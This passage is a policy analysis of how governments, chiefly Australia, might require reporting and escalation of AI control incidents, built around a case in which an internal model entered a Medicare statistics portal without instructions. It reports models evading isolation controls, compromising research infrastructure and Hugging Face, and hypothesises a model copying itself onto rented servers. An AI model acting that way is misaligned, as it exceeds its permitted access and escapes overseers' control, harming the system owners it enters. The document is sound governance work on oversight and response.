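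A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same definition of catastrophic risk. Reports are due within 72 hours. They go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

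Illinois also sets a 72-hour deadline, but developers there must report to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Sources disagree on when this duty starts. Fischer and Presta say that the law takes effect at the beginning of 2027, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) dates the core requirements from January 2028. The later date is probably right for reporting, because Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says that the state's first public summary of incidents is due in 2029, and in California and New York the first summary comes a year after reporting begins.

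The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but doesn't set a number of days. The EU's voluntary code of practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report a major disruption of critical infrastructure.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes the strictest deadline covered here. Developers would have 24 hours from discovery to notify a government agency, which could then coordinate emergency containment.

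| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
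| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Ortega's proposal | Events that weaken the safety case for a publicly deployed model | 24 hours from discovery | A government agency |

All three states also require developers to report an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours to an authority suited to the emergency, such as the police.

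A company that uses an agent may notice odd behaviour before its developer does, and outside researchers sometimes find incidents the developer has missed. California and New York partly address this by letting the public report incidents through the same office as developers.

### When should the clock start?

California's reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, because a deadline that ran from the incident itself would often pass before anyone knew about it. But a company that found strange logs could argue that it didn't discover an incident until it had analyzed them for several weeks.

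New York's wording leaves less room for this. According to the New York State Senate, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough facts for "a reasonable belief" that one has. A company therefore cannot delay the deadline by putting off its final conclusion. People could still dispute what counts as reasonable, but the company's internal messages would help settle such disputes.

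Both approaches have a perverse effect, because a company that never checks its logs will have nothing to report. In the Philadelphia case that Hoefer describes, most of the delay came before Anthropic detected the false tip. A reporting deadline therefore works best alongside a duty to monitor agents and keep their logs.

The first report can be short. California and New York both let developers file an amended report when they learn more, so a developer can report before its information is complete. Under a rule like this, OpenAI could have sent what it had in August and corrected the details later.

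### The Medicare case under each deadline

OpenAI had documented the Medicare event by 12 August and wrote to Services Australia on 10 September, 29 days later. If a deadline had applied and the clock had started on 12 August, the results would have been:

| Deadline | When it would have run out | How late OpenAI's email would have been |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 13 August | 28 days |
| 72 hours | 15 August | 26 days |
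| 15 days | 27 August | 14 days |

The email would have been late under all three. If OpenAI's staff understood what had happened before they wrote it down, the deadlines would have run out even earlier.

The last column also shows how many days each deadline could have saved if OpenAI had reported at the last permitted moment. Shortening the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would have saved another 12 days, while shortening it from 72 hours to 24 would have saved only two more. Those two days hardly matter for an agent that finished its task in June, but they could matter a great deal for one that was still running.

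Even the 24-hour deadline would have removed only about a third of the 83 days before the government heard about the event. Most of the rest was the time OpenAI took to find it, which no reporting deadline would have shortened.

### Why some of these laws might not have applied

The California law was in force in August, and it also covers models that the public cannot use. Its reporting form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use of a model. But nobody died or was injured in the Medicare case, and reading aggregate statistics did not cause anything close to $1 billion in damage. The fourth category would apply only if the model had deceived OpenAI in a way that raised catastrophic risk, and there is no public evidence that it did.

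The New York and Illinois laws use essentially the same definition, so they probably would not have covered the event either, even if they had been in effect.

A report to California might not have reached Australia anyway. The state's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, according to the text of the law published by Counsel Stack, a legal research site. The law doesn't list foreign governments, so Australia would have had to rely on the US federal government to pass the warning on.

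New York's office has more freedom to share reports. It may send them to "other governmental entities at its discretion", according to IRMI, an insurance research publisher. That might include a foreign government, but the law does not require the office to tell one.

It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act applies to the Medicare incident. The model was experimental and for internal use, while the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market. The event also doesn't fit easily into the Act's list of serious harms. Fischer and Presta describe a similar doubt about the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance is not binding. OpenAI did report the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.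 A developer can therefore get into trouble over what it reports as well as when it reports.

Ortega's proposal has the shortest deadline, but it covers only systems available to the public, so it would not have applied to this model either. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write safety cases for internal use too. After 2026 there is a good argument for doing so, because models without the usual public safeguards can reach outside systems during testing.

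Australia had a reporting law for cyber incidents, but it did not apply to OpenAI. CISC's official guidance, *Notification of Cyber Security Incidents*, explains that the duty falls on specified critical infrastructure entities. They have 12 hours to report an incident with a significant impact and 72 hours to report a less serious one. These rules rest on the assumption that the organisation under attack will be the first to know about the attack.

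### What Australia might require

In Recommendation 3 of the official review, PM&C recommends that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover misaligned behaviour and "agentic cyber incidents" (those in which AI agents carry out the intrusion). The government has since listed rapid notification among six duties it may place on AI companies. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), a Reuters report, goes further than the recommendation by presenting mandatory reporting as decided.

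The recommendation covers much more than the American laws, since a model can misbehave without hurting anyone. It would almost certainly cover the Medicare event, but it sets no deadline in hours and does not specify who would receive the report. "Misaligned behaviour" could also include a chatbot giving a rude answer, so the legislation planned for 2027 will need a narrower trigger. One option is to require a report whenever an agent gets past an access control on a system that its operator has no permission to enter.

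It is not yet certain that the new law would cover a repeat of the June incident. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether the incident would have breached the proposed laws.

### One reporting point or several?

With a single reporting point, one team could have combined the four notices that OpenAI sent to separate Australian bodies in September. A developer would also know whom to contact without first having to decide whether it had a cyber incident, a privacy breach or something else.

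Australian companies appear to want a single reporting point for their existing duties. The Australian Government's *Independent Review of the SOCI Act* (2026), which examines the country's critical infrastructure law, says the people and organisations consulted broadly agreed on a "report once" model. They would naturally prefer less paperwork, so their support is not strong evidence that a single point makes responses faster. They also agreed on extending the law to AI services, which could bring some AI companies under its 12-hour and 72-hour reporting deadlines.

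The main risk of a single point of contact is that one unread email, like OpenAI's in September, can delay everyone. A central file of unrepaired weaknesses would also be very attractive to foreign spies. And if the contact were a regulator, developers might hesitate to call it during the first confused hours of an incident.

With several channels, a warning can get through even if one office misses it, and a developer can call specialists it already knows. But each office may assume another one is handling the incident. The United States already runs this risk because it has several federal channels.

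The best compromise is probably for developers to report to one office, which automatically copies the report to others. In Australia, ASD's duty staff could take the call and immediately pass the report to the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute. Reporting to ASD would satisfy the developer's legal duty, so it would not have to notify other offices.

New York's office can accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard, but the developer must send New York a copy of its report at the same time as it reports to federal authorities. An Australian law could similarly require developers to send Australia a copy of their reports to foreign regulators. If OpenAI told California about an incident on an Australian website, the Australian government would get the report on the same day.

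### Should developers report near misses?

A rule that covers only successful break-ins would miss useful leads, such as the failed attempts on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare before the Medicare break-in. If an official had heard about those attempts promptly, they might have asked what the agents did next.

Recommendation 4 mentions near misses as well as incidents. According to Hoefer, GovAI, an AI governance think tank, has also recommended expanding reporting regimes to cover near misses and encouraging early, candid reports. Ortega notes that American reporting rules for aviation, nuclear power and research on dangerous organisms already cover near misses or early signs of harm.

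Ortega's trigger is the most precise attempt to include them. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk to national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would be a reportable incident. Suppose a developer claimed that its model could not help a technically skilled amateur find and exploit software flaws. If such an amateur then did so with the model's help, the developer would have to report it, even if the amateur caused no damage.

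This gives developers a clear test, but it also lets them influence how much they have to report. A company that makes many specific claims will have more to report than one that makes a few vague ones. Officials would therefore have to check that the original argument was detailed enough.

The main argument against near-miss reporting is that it would produce too many reports. Agents run into blocked pages and refused passwords all the time, and OpenAI had billions of runs to search. If every failed attempt led to a report, officials could overlook the dangerous ones. Companies might also search less thoroughly if each discovery created more legal work.

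Two deadlines would reduce this problem. A developer would report a near miss within a day if the agent was still running, or if only luck had prevented serious harm. The rest could go into a summary every three months, which would give the number of attempts and the total number of runs so that officials could see how common the attempts were. California already requires large developers to send a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

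### Limited use protection

Limited use protection legally restricts how the government may use what a company tells it during an incident. This could make developers less afraid to report early and frankly. Recommendation 4 is that the government explore protections "analogous to existing Limited Use protections" for AI developers and others who report incidents.

The existing protections are in the Cyber Security Act 2024 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024). They apply to information that companies volunteer and to one kind of compulsory report, which some businesses must make to the government after paying a ransom to hackers. Officials may use or disclose that report only for permitted purposes, and the Act restricts its use as evidence against the business. The government could combine a duty to report with similar limits for AI by acting on recommendations 3 and 4 together.

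The American state laws give developers less protection. California exempts their reports from public records requests, which keeps the reports from journalists and competitors. But the state can share the reports with other agencies, and Illinois requires developers to report directly to the attorney general, who might later take them to court.

Limited use restricts what officials may do with a company's report, but it does not give the company immunity, because investigators can still gather the same facts from server logs, witnesses or the company's own files. The objection that a company could avoid liability by putting its most damaging facts in a report is therefore weaker than it sounds.

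But the objection is stronger for AI incidents than for ordinary cyber incidents. The existing rules mainly help victims, such as a hospital that criminals have locked out of its own systems. When an AI agent breaks into a website on its own initiative, the company that reports it may also be at fault. The company also holds most of the evidence, so investigators may have few other sources, especially if it is overseas.

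Limited use for AI developers is probably still worth having, because a late warning can put other systems at risk. But the company should have to report on time, tell the truth and preserve its logs. The protection should cover the report but not the logs, and it should not stop officials from telling victims what they need to know to protect themselves. A company that knowingly left out that its agent had obtained passwords would lose the protection.

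### Warning the victim as well

The California and New York laws require developers to report to public authorities, but they do not require them to tell the owner of a system their model entered. If the agent in the Medicare case had entered a private clinic's server instead, and the developer had told only the government, the clinic would have remained exposed until an official warned it.

The October guidance from NIST and its partner agencies tells developers to coordinate with affected parties, but it is voluntary. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, Parnes (2026) argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. A binding duty to warn them would help, because the owner of an affected system is often the only one who can fix the vulnerability and check whether anyone else has used it. The owner also needs to save its logs before its systems overwrite them,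 and each week of delay makes that less likely.

A developer may have reason to wait before telling the victim, who could reveal the weakness before repairing it or alert a criminal whom the police are watching. If there is a human suspect, the police could ask for a short delay. In a control incident there is usually no suspect to alert, so the developer should normally tell the victim and the government on the same day.

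The contents of the warning matter too. California and New York ask for the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. This is enough to open a file, but it leaves out much of what an owner or a duty officer needs. A better first notice would answer these questions:

- Did an AI agent do this without instructions, and is it still running?
- Which systems did it enter or try to enter, and when?
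- What did it read, change or take, and how certain is the developer?
- Is the weakness still open?
- Who at the developer can answer questions now, at any hour?

A notice that began with the first question would have been much harder to mistake for an ordinary bug report than OpenAI's email was.

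## When should an incident move up a level, and who decides?

An incident should move up a level when it has done serious damage, or when it shows that something dangerous could happen again. Most governments rank incidents on a fixed scale of severity levels, which mainly measure damage. The level determines who must be told and who takes charge. In the Medicare case, a rule based on the model's behaviour would have required a call to the National Cyber Security Coordinator about a week before the Coordinator heard about the incident.

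### The British and American scales

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sorts cyber incidents into six categories:

| Category | What puts an incident here | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. National emergency | Lasting disruption of essential services or harm to national security, with severe consequences or deaths | Ministers and the Cabinet Office lead through COBR; the NCSC coordinates the response |
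| 2. Highly significant | Serious effects on central government, essential services, the economy or much of the population | The NCSC usually leads and can go to COBR |
| 3. Significant | Serious effects on a large organisation or local government, or a considerable risk to central government | The NCSC usually leads |
| 4. Substantial | Serious effects on a medium-sized organisation, or a considerable risk to a large one | The NCSC or the police lead |
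| 5. Moderate | An attack on a small organisation, or early signs of activity against a large one or the government | The police lead |
| 6. Localised | An attack on an individual, or early signs of activity against a smaller organisation | Automated advice or a local police response |

An incident in which an AI agent read harmless statistics on a British government website would be hard to categorise. Officials would put it in category 5, led by the police, if they saw it as an early sign of activity against the government, or in category 3, led by the NCSC, if they saw a considerable risk to central government. Their choice would depend largely on whether they expected the model to do it again.

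The American scale has six levels, which measure the likely effect on the interests that the national cyber plan protects, such as national security and public confidence:

| Level | Likely effect | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Baseline | None of consequence, or nobody has confirmed the event | Routine handling |
| 1. Low | Unlikely to affect these interests | Routine handling |
| 2. Medium | May affect them | Agencies respond through their usual channels |
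| 3. High | Likely to affect them demonstrably | The incident counts as "significant", and agencies can form a coordination group |
| 4. Severe | Likely to affect them significantly | As for level 3 |
| 5. Emergency | An imminent threat to widespread critical services, the government's stability or lives | As for level 3, with the greatest urgency |

Most of the difference in who responds comes at level 3. An agent's harmless visit to a website would probably stay at level 1.

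### Australia's three scales

Australia has separate scales for grading an incident, declaring it a national matter and deciding how much coordination it needs.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) grades incidents in six categories, based on what happened to the system and how important the victim is. Xinhua's *Australian cyber incident responses up 21 pct year-on-year* (2026) reports that ASD's cyber centre responded to 1,524 incidents in 2025–26. Of these, 576 targeted federal agencies or critical infrastructure and 40 were "extensive", but none cut off an essential system. The entry into the Medicare portal would probably fall near the middle of the scale, because the damage was small but the victim was a federal agency.

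The steps for declaring a national incident are in the National Cyber Security Committee's *Cyber Incident Management Arrangements for Australian Governments*:

| Step | When it applies | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber incident | An unwanted or unexpected event affects a system or its data | The affected agency or state | It responds under its own arrangements |
| National cyber incident | The incident could significantly affect several jurisdictions, or they need to respond together | ASD's cyber centre, in consultation with the committee | Federal and state officials coordinate; the Coordinator can activate consequence management with the National Emergency Management Agency (NEMA) |
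| National cyber crisis | For example, loss of life, severe economic damage or a threat to national security | The committee, with the Coordinator and NEMA | Lead ministers take charge under the national crisis arrangements |

States can ask ASD to call the committee together and consider a declaration. ASD also announces when a national incident is over, after consulting the committee.

The 2024 crisis framework from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet adds four tiers of coordination for any hazard. At Tier 1, where the impact is limited, the coordinating agency supports whoever is handling the crisis. At Tier 2 (major) and Tier 3 (severe), it coordinates the federal response, though it can ask NEMA to take over a Tier 3 crisis beyond its capacity. At Tier 4 (extreme to catastrophic), NEMA coordinates and the Prime Minister is the lead minister by default.

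The lead official, normally the Coordinator in a cyber incident, sets the tier and reviews it as the crisis develops. PM&C can also set the first tier and change it later. Neither can set a tier until someone tells them about the incident, so the tiers do little to help early warnings reach the right people.

The same problem weakens two of the examples of when a national incident might become a crisis: ministers are formally considering it, or the community expects national leadership. Both allow officials to act before there is much damage, but ministers and the public must first know about the incident.

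### Why an AI incident can score too low

The Australian scales cover potential harm as well as harm that has already happened. The framework includes "potential or realised" consequences, and the committee's test for a national incident includes potential effects. One of the committee's examples is malicious activity whose cause and possible geographic reach are uncertain. This example would have fit the Medicare case fairly well if the activity had been malicious.

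Analysts usually estimate potential harm from the affected system alone. This can miss risks elsewhere, because a developer can run thousands of copies of the same AI model at once. For example, if a statistics portal holds no patient records and staff are fixing the vulnerability, the remaining risk looks small, but other copies of the model may now pose a risk to other systems.

If a model breaks into an outside system once in every 100 million runs, a billion runs would produce about ten break-ins on average. OpenAI had billions of training and evaluation runs to search, so even very rare behaviour could matter. An analyst who graded each break-in separately might give all ten a low score.

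A small incident can also reveal that the developer has lost control. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its models got around controls meant to isolate them during internal tests. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Even if the stolen data had been worthless, the failure of those controls would have been a reason to warn other organisations.

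A common severity scale for control incidents would help, but NIST, NSA and CISA left severity scores for future work in their October 2026 practices. They suggested two possible factors: what the agent did without instructions, and how much it affected internal or external systems. The first would let an incident score highly even if it did little damage. Until a common scale exists, developers may have a reason to score their own incidents low, because severity can affect which of the practices apply.

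China has gone further by setting severity levels for AI incidents. Its guidelines for generative AI services use the country's four usual emergency grades: ordinary, relatively major, major and especially major. This lets officials grade an AI incident without first deciding whether it is a cyber incident. But the grades appear to depend mostly on the damage, so a harmless break-in might receive a low grade in China too.

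### Triggers that do not depend on harm

A government could keep its existing scales and add a short list of facts that require a call to the Coordinator, whatever the damage. The triggers proposed below draw on existing documents, but none of those documents uses them as rules for calling the Coordinator.

| Proposed trigger | When it would apply | Source of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Uninstructed action | An AI agent got past an access control on someone else's system, and there is no sign that anyone told it to | The definition of a control incident by NIST, NSA and CISA |
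| Novelty | Duty staff cannot find an earlier Australian case with the same cause | PM&C's finding that uncertainty about novelty delayed wider consideration |
| Model still running | The developer has not confirmed that it has stopped or restricted the model | The advice from NIST, NSA and CISA to build ways of stopping agents rapidly |
| Several victims | The same developer's models have affected at least two organisations | The test for a national incident in the *Cyber Incident Management Arrangements for Australian Governments* |
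| Foreign developer | The company that holds the records is overseas | The lead official's duty to deal with other countries in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's framework |

Uninstructed action is probably the best of these for deciding whether to make the first call. It covers what was unusual about the Medicare case, and an analyst can often recognise it from a short report. The analyst will sometimes be wrong, for example when the AI was following commands an attacker had hidden in a web page. The rule should treat an unexplained action as uninstructed until someone shows otherwise, because a wrong guess would lead to only one unnecessary phone call.

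Novelty is a less reliable trigger, since officials could not settle in September whether the Medicare incident was new. It would also miss a second break-in like the one at Medicare, even though a repeat would arguably be more worrying because it would show that the first was not a fluke.

Most frontier developers are not Australian, so the fact that a developer is foreign is very weak evidence of how serious an incident is. It is more useful for deciding whom to invite, such as someone from the foreign affairs department.

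If the model is still running or there are several victims, officials have a strong reason to involve more senior people. Staff often have to ask the developer whether either is true, so they should not wait for an answer before making the first call.

### The Medicare case, hour by hour

Take the arrival of OpenAI's email, at 2.42am on Thursday 10 September, as hour 0. Staff found it on Friday afternoon, at hour 35.5. The table shows when each trigger would have required a call to the Coordinator, allowing one hour to make the call once the trigger applied:

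| Trigger | When staff could have known | Latest time for the call | Hours after the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninstructed action | 2.12pm Friday, from the email | 3.12pm Friday | 36.5 |
| Foreign developer | 2.12pm Friday, from the sender's name | 3.12pm Friday | 36.5 |
| Novelty | 3.12pm Friday, after an hour looking for earlier cases | 4.12pm Friday | 37.5 |
| Model still running | 6.12pm Friday, if OpenAI had not answered within four hours | 7.12pm Friday | 40.5 |
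| Several victims | About 2am Saturday, from OpenAI | About 3am Saturday | About 48 |
| What actually happened | | About Saturday 19 September | About 216 |

Applying the uninstructed action trigger takes some interpretation. In the passages Information Age quotes from the email, OpenAI did not indicate that anyone had told the model to break in, so the rule about unexplained actions would have applied.

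OpenAI's assurance about continuing access covered only this server, so staff would have had to ask whether the model was still running and could reach other websites. It was 2.12pm on Friday in Canberra and 9.12pm on Thursday in San Francisco, so OpenAI might well not have answered that evening. The rule therefore needs a default for when no answer comes.

The figure for several victims assumes that OpenAI answered when its offices opened on Friday morning, about 2am on Saturday in Canberra. OpenAI had notified Services Australia and the Victorian health department on the same day, so it knew by then that there was more than one victim. If both had reported to ASD promptly, ASD could have connected the two reports without OpenAI's help.

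Every trigger would have brought the call forward by about seven days or a little more. The saving is approximate because the hour at which the Coordinator heard is not public. Counting nine full days from the email gives 216 hours, which divide roughly as follows:

| Stage | Hours |
|---|---|
| The email sat unread | 35.5 |
| Services Australia checked whether the weakness was real | Between 82 and 106 |
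| ASD also knew, but the Coordinator did not | Between 75 and 99 |

The last two ranges depend on when staff confirmed the weakness and called ASD on Tuesday 15 September. Together they total 180.5 hours, about five-sixths of the delay. The triggers would have removed nearly all of that time, because staff can call the Coordinator first and check the weakness afterwards. They would not have shortened the first 35.5 hours, because a trigger cannot work until somebody reads the report.

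### From the inbox to cabinet

The path below is a proposal for any report that might involve an AI agent acting without instructions. It follows the earlier suggestion that the Coordinator should lead until PM&C confirms the Coordinator as lead or chooses another.

| Decision | Who takes it | Time limit | When to stand down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Might an AI agent have acted without instructions? | The duty analyst at the agency that receives the report | 1 hour after it arrives, then an immediate call to ASD | The report clearly does not involve such an agent; it goes through the ordinary cyber process |
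| Does any trigger apply, or is it too early to rule one out? | ASD's duty officer, who calls the Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute if so | 1 hour after the agency's call | ASD can rule out every trigger; otherwise it can recommend closing the case, but the Coordinator decides |
| Does this need a coordinated response, and at what tier? | The Coordinator or a deputy on call | 4 hours after ASD's call | A person directed the agent, or it stayed within its permissions; ASD handles what remains |
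| Who should lead from here? | A PM&C deputy secretary | 24 hours after ASD's call | No other lead is needed; the Coordinator stays in charge |
| Does the Prime Minister need to act? | The Minister for Cyber Security, or the new lead minister | 24 hours after ASD's call, or 1 hour after learning that an active model threatens lives or essential services | No decision needs the Prime Minister or cabinet; the minister gets updates |
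| Should the National Security Committee of Cabinet meet? | The Prime Minister | The same day as the minister's request | Ministers have made the decisions that only they can make; the lead minister takes over again |

The escalation path fits existing powers fairly well, so the main changes would be the deadlines and the duty to call before anyone has confirmed the damage.

In the Medicare case, the analyst would have read the email by 3.42am on Thursday, and the Coordinator would have heard about it by 4.42am. PM&C would have had until 4.42am on Friday to decide who would lead the response. That deadline would have fallen nine and a half hours before anyone at Services Australia actually opened the email.

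The incident probably would not have gone to the cabinet committee, because the urgent work was to question OpenAI and look for other victims. The minister could have told the Prime Minister's office by Friday morning and left the rest to officials. Ministers would have had a stronger reason to meet if OpenAI had refused to answer or the model had still been entering government systems.

Services Australia could have its round-the-clock security centre watch the public inbox. Smaller agencies without such a centre could forward their inboxes to ASD. Agencies would also have to practise, because a new rule could easily exist on paper without changing what analysts do overnight. The Australian National Audit Office found that Services Australia had only partly designed and implemented its procedures for managing cyber incidents.

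Ending the whole response should require a stricter test than confirming that one website's vulnerability is fixed. Currently, ASD ends a national incident when it no longer significantly affects several jurisdictions or needs a joint response. For an AI incident, the Coordinator should also wait until the developer has stopped or restricted similar agents and the AI Safety Institute has had a chance to object. Otherwise, officials could end the response while the same model was breaking into another agency's systems.

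It should also be easy to move an incident back down. An incident that stays at a high level because nobody wants to be the one to lower it will keep senior people busy needlessly. The Coordinator could let each level lapse after 72 hours unless an official gives a written reason to keep it.

### The cost of false alarms

Lower thresholds will produce more false alarms. If duty officers get too many, they may start to treat every call as routine. Telling more people about a weakness also makes it more likely to leak before engineers have fixed it. And a minister who hears an unconfirmed report may repeat it in public.

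In its own work, ASD already accepts that many of its warnings will not uncover an incident. *Australia's spies are sharing intelligence with hacking targets* (Martin, 2026) reports that ASD's 4,400 or so notifications in a year helped victims identify more than 360 incidents, or about one for every 12 notifications. An alert to 340 organisations about flaws in some web hosting software helped confirm more than 60 incidents, or nearly one for every five organisations. Some of the other warnings may have prevented an attack.

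A call is worth making if *p* × *m* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the incident matters, *m* is the harm from hearing about it late and *c* is the effort of the call, measured in the same unit as *m*. Suppose a call takes two officials 15 minutes each, or half an hour of work in total, and a late warning causes 100 hours of extra work. The call is worthwhile if there is more than a 0.5% chance that the incident matters. These numbers are illustrative, but the threshold for a phone call should be low because a call takes so little work compared with what a late warning can cause.

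The threshold for interrupting a minister should be much higher, because ministers have less time and their involvement can turn a technical question into a public one before anyone knows the answer. In the proposed path, the Coordinator's staff would close most false alarms within four hours, and nobody would call a cabinet meeting just because a trigger applied.

The number of calls depends heavily on the wording of the trigger. If ASD had called the Coordinator about all 576 incidents that targeted federal agencies or critical infrastructure, it would have made about 11 calls a week. At 15 minutes each, the calls would have taken 144 hours over the year. An office could manage that, but it is too much for one senior official, especially at night.

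A trigger that covered every incident "involving AI" could come close to that number, because attackers increasingly use AI as a tool. According to Xinhua, Defence Minister Richard Marles said in ASD's annual report that AI had been "the defining force in the cyber threat landscape" over the past year. An attack by a person using a model should therefore be rated on the ordinary severity scale. The special triggers should cover agents that got past an access control without being told to, but not the many that only ran into a blocked page.

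That would probably mean far fewer calls now. OpenAI had notified about 100 organisations by early October. Even if all of them had been in Australia and had made separate calls spread over a year, there would have been about two calls a week. Other developers would add to the total, and the number could rise quickly as companies run more agents.

The Coordinator could review the triggers every six months by counting how many calls led to any action. If almost none did, the threshold could go up. Staff should also check a sample of reports that never reached the Coordinator, because tired officials will complain about too many calls, but a missed incident may go unnoticed for months.

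## What can a government order, and what if the developer is abroad?

The Australian government can force a critical infrastructure company to act in an emergency, but it has no clear power to make an AI developer stop a model. If the developer is abroad, officials mostly have to ask it to cooperate.

A coordinator can call a meeting, ask questions and suggest who does what, but cannot order anyone to act. The National Cyber Security Coordinator is in this position with both agencies and companies. Coordination is often enough, because most companies also want the incident to end. It may not be enough if a developer thinks officials are exaggerating the risk, or if stopping the model would ruin an expensive training run.

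### Who can order what

The table covers four things that a response to an AI incident might need:

| Need | Australia | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's logs | Police with a warrant, if they suspect a crime and can reach the records (Crimes Act 1914) | The European Commission, from developers of general-purpose models (AI Act) | Prosecutors, through a subpoena or warrant |
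| A pause or withdrawal of the model | No body has a power designed for this | The Commission, for models on the European market (AI Act) | No body has a clear power |
| Isolation of an affected service | The service's owner; the Home Affairs secretary, for critical infrastructure (Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018) | National authorities, for essential services (national laws under the NIS2 Directive) | The Homeland Security secretary, for civilian federal agencies (Federal Information Security Modernization Act 2014) |
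| Help from a data centre | The Home Affairs secretary, if the incident threatens critical infrastructure (the 2018 Act) | National authorities (national laws under NIS2) | Mostly voluntary, apart from court orders |

The biggest difference is in the second row. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But like the Act's reporting duty, this power might not have applied to the internal model in the Medicare case.

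Developers can stop their own models. OpenAI's Jason Kwon told the Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had added monitoring that lets staff halt training if a model misuses the internet, Xinhua reported. Australia has no legal way to require staff to halt training.

Isolating a service is much easier, because the owner can usually disconnect it. Services Australia did not need an emergency power to close its own portal. For other federal agencies, the Home Affairs secretary can issue binding directions under the government's protective security policy. In February 2025, the secretary used one to require agencies to remove products made by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

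### Australia's emergency powers over critical infrastructure

The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act covers sectors such as energy, banking, health care, and data storage and processing. CISC's *Government Assistance*, guidance from the infrastructure security centre in Home Affairs, describes three emergency powers. For each one, the Home Affairs minister must first authorise the department's secretary to act:

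- **Information-gathering direction.** The secretary can require a company to provide information about the incident that officials need to decide whether to use the other powers.
- **Action direction.** The secretary can require a company to do something specific, if it is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps itself. The order must be necessary, proportionate and technically feasible.
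- **Intervention request.** The secretary can ask the authorised agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), to act on the company's systems. The Prime Minister and the defence minister must agree, and an action direction must be unlikely to work.

All three are last resorts. They are available only if the incident is affecting or about to affect a critical infrastructure asset, it seriously threatens Australia's national interests, and no other regulatory system can deal with it. The Medicare incident would almost certainly not have met these conditions, because it did so little damage.

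An amending law, the *Enhanced Response and Prevention* Act (2024, Federal Register of Legislation), extended the first two powers on 20 December 2024 to serious incidents that are not cyber incidents. If a faulty model left drug allergies out of patient summaries across several large hospitals, officials could now order the hospitals to stop using it without first proving that this was a cyber incident. They could also give directions to several companies at once. But ASD can still intervene only in a cyber incident.

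A Department of Home Affairs chart of the procedure still refers only to cyber incidents. An official who relied on it during an AI failure could wrongly conclude that the powers did not apply, so the chart is worth correcting.

The chart also shows that officials must try voluntary cooperation first, and that the secretary must apply for a new authorisation if the first order does not resolve the incident. These steps protect companies from hasty orders but could take too long if an agent is moving between systems within minutes. The courts offer less protection than usual because companies cannot challenge these decisions under the main statute for reviewing government decisions, according to the law firm Lander & Rogers. The secretary must instead report each use of the powers to parliament's intelligence and security committee.

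### Does the law miss AI computing?

Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler argue in Open Forum that the critical infrastructure law does not treat frontier AI computing and running models as a distinct source of risk. They want the law, including its emergency powers where relevant, to clearly cover companies that supply large amounts of AI computing power.

They are right about everyday duties. Whether the law covers a data centre depends mainly on whose data it handles, such as a government department's or a bank's. A centre that only trains models for a developer may handle no such data. The 2024 changes extended the law to more data storage systems, but only those that an infrastructure company owns or operates. The changes would not cover a developer's servers just because a hospital sent patient records to a model running on them.

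The gap is smaller in an emergency. If an incident threatens a critical asset, the minister can also authorise directions about other assets in the listed sectors, which include data storage and processing. If a model running in a Sydney data centre were disrupting hospitals, Home Affairs could probably order the centre's operator to disconnect the model.

But suppose the same model had only copied itself onto rented servers and was not yet threatening a hospital or power company. Officials would struggle to show that the model was likely to affect a critical asset, so they might have to wait while it made more copies. Listing large AI computing centres as critical assets would partly solve this, because the model's escape could then count as an incident affecting the centre itself.

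The Australian Government is already writing rules for large data centres. They are expected to cover power, grid connection, energy efficiency and water use, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026). The government could also require data centres to keep someone on call who can disconnect a customer's model, which would cost little compared with meeting the power requirements.

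### The proposed AI safety regulator

On 10 November 2026, Albanese announced plans for a regulator to enforce new safety and security standards on frontier developers. So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, lists six obligations under consideration. Companies would have to:

- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment
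- identify and reduce serious risks from their models
- notify the government of incidents
- allow independent assessment of their models
- publish and maintain safety and security frameworks
- respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes

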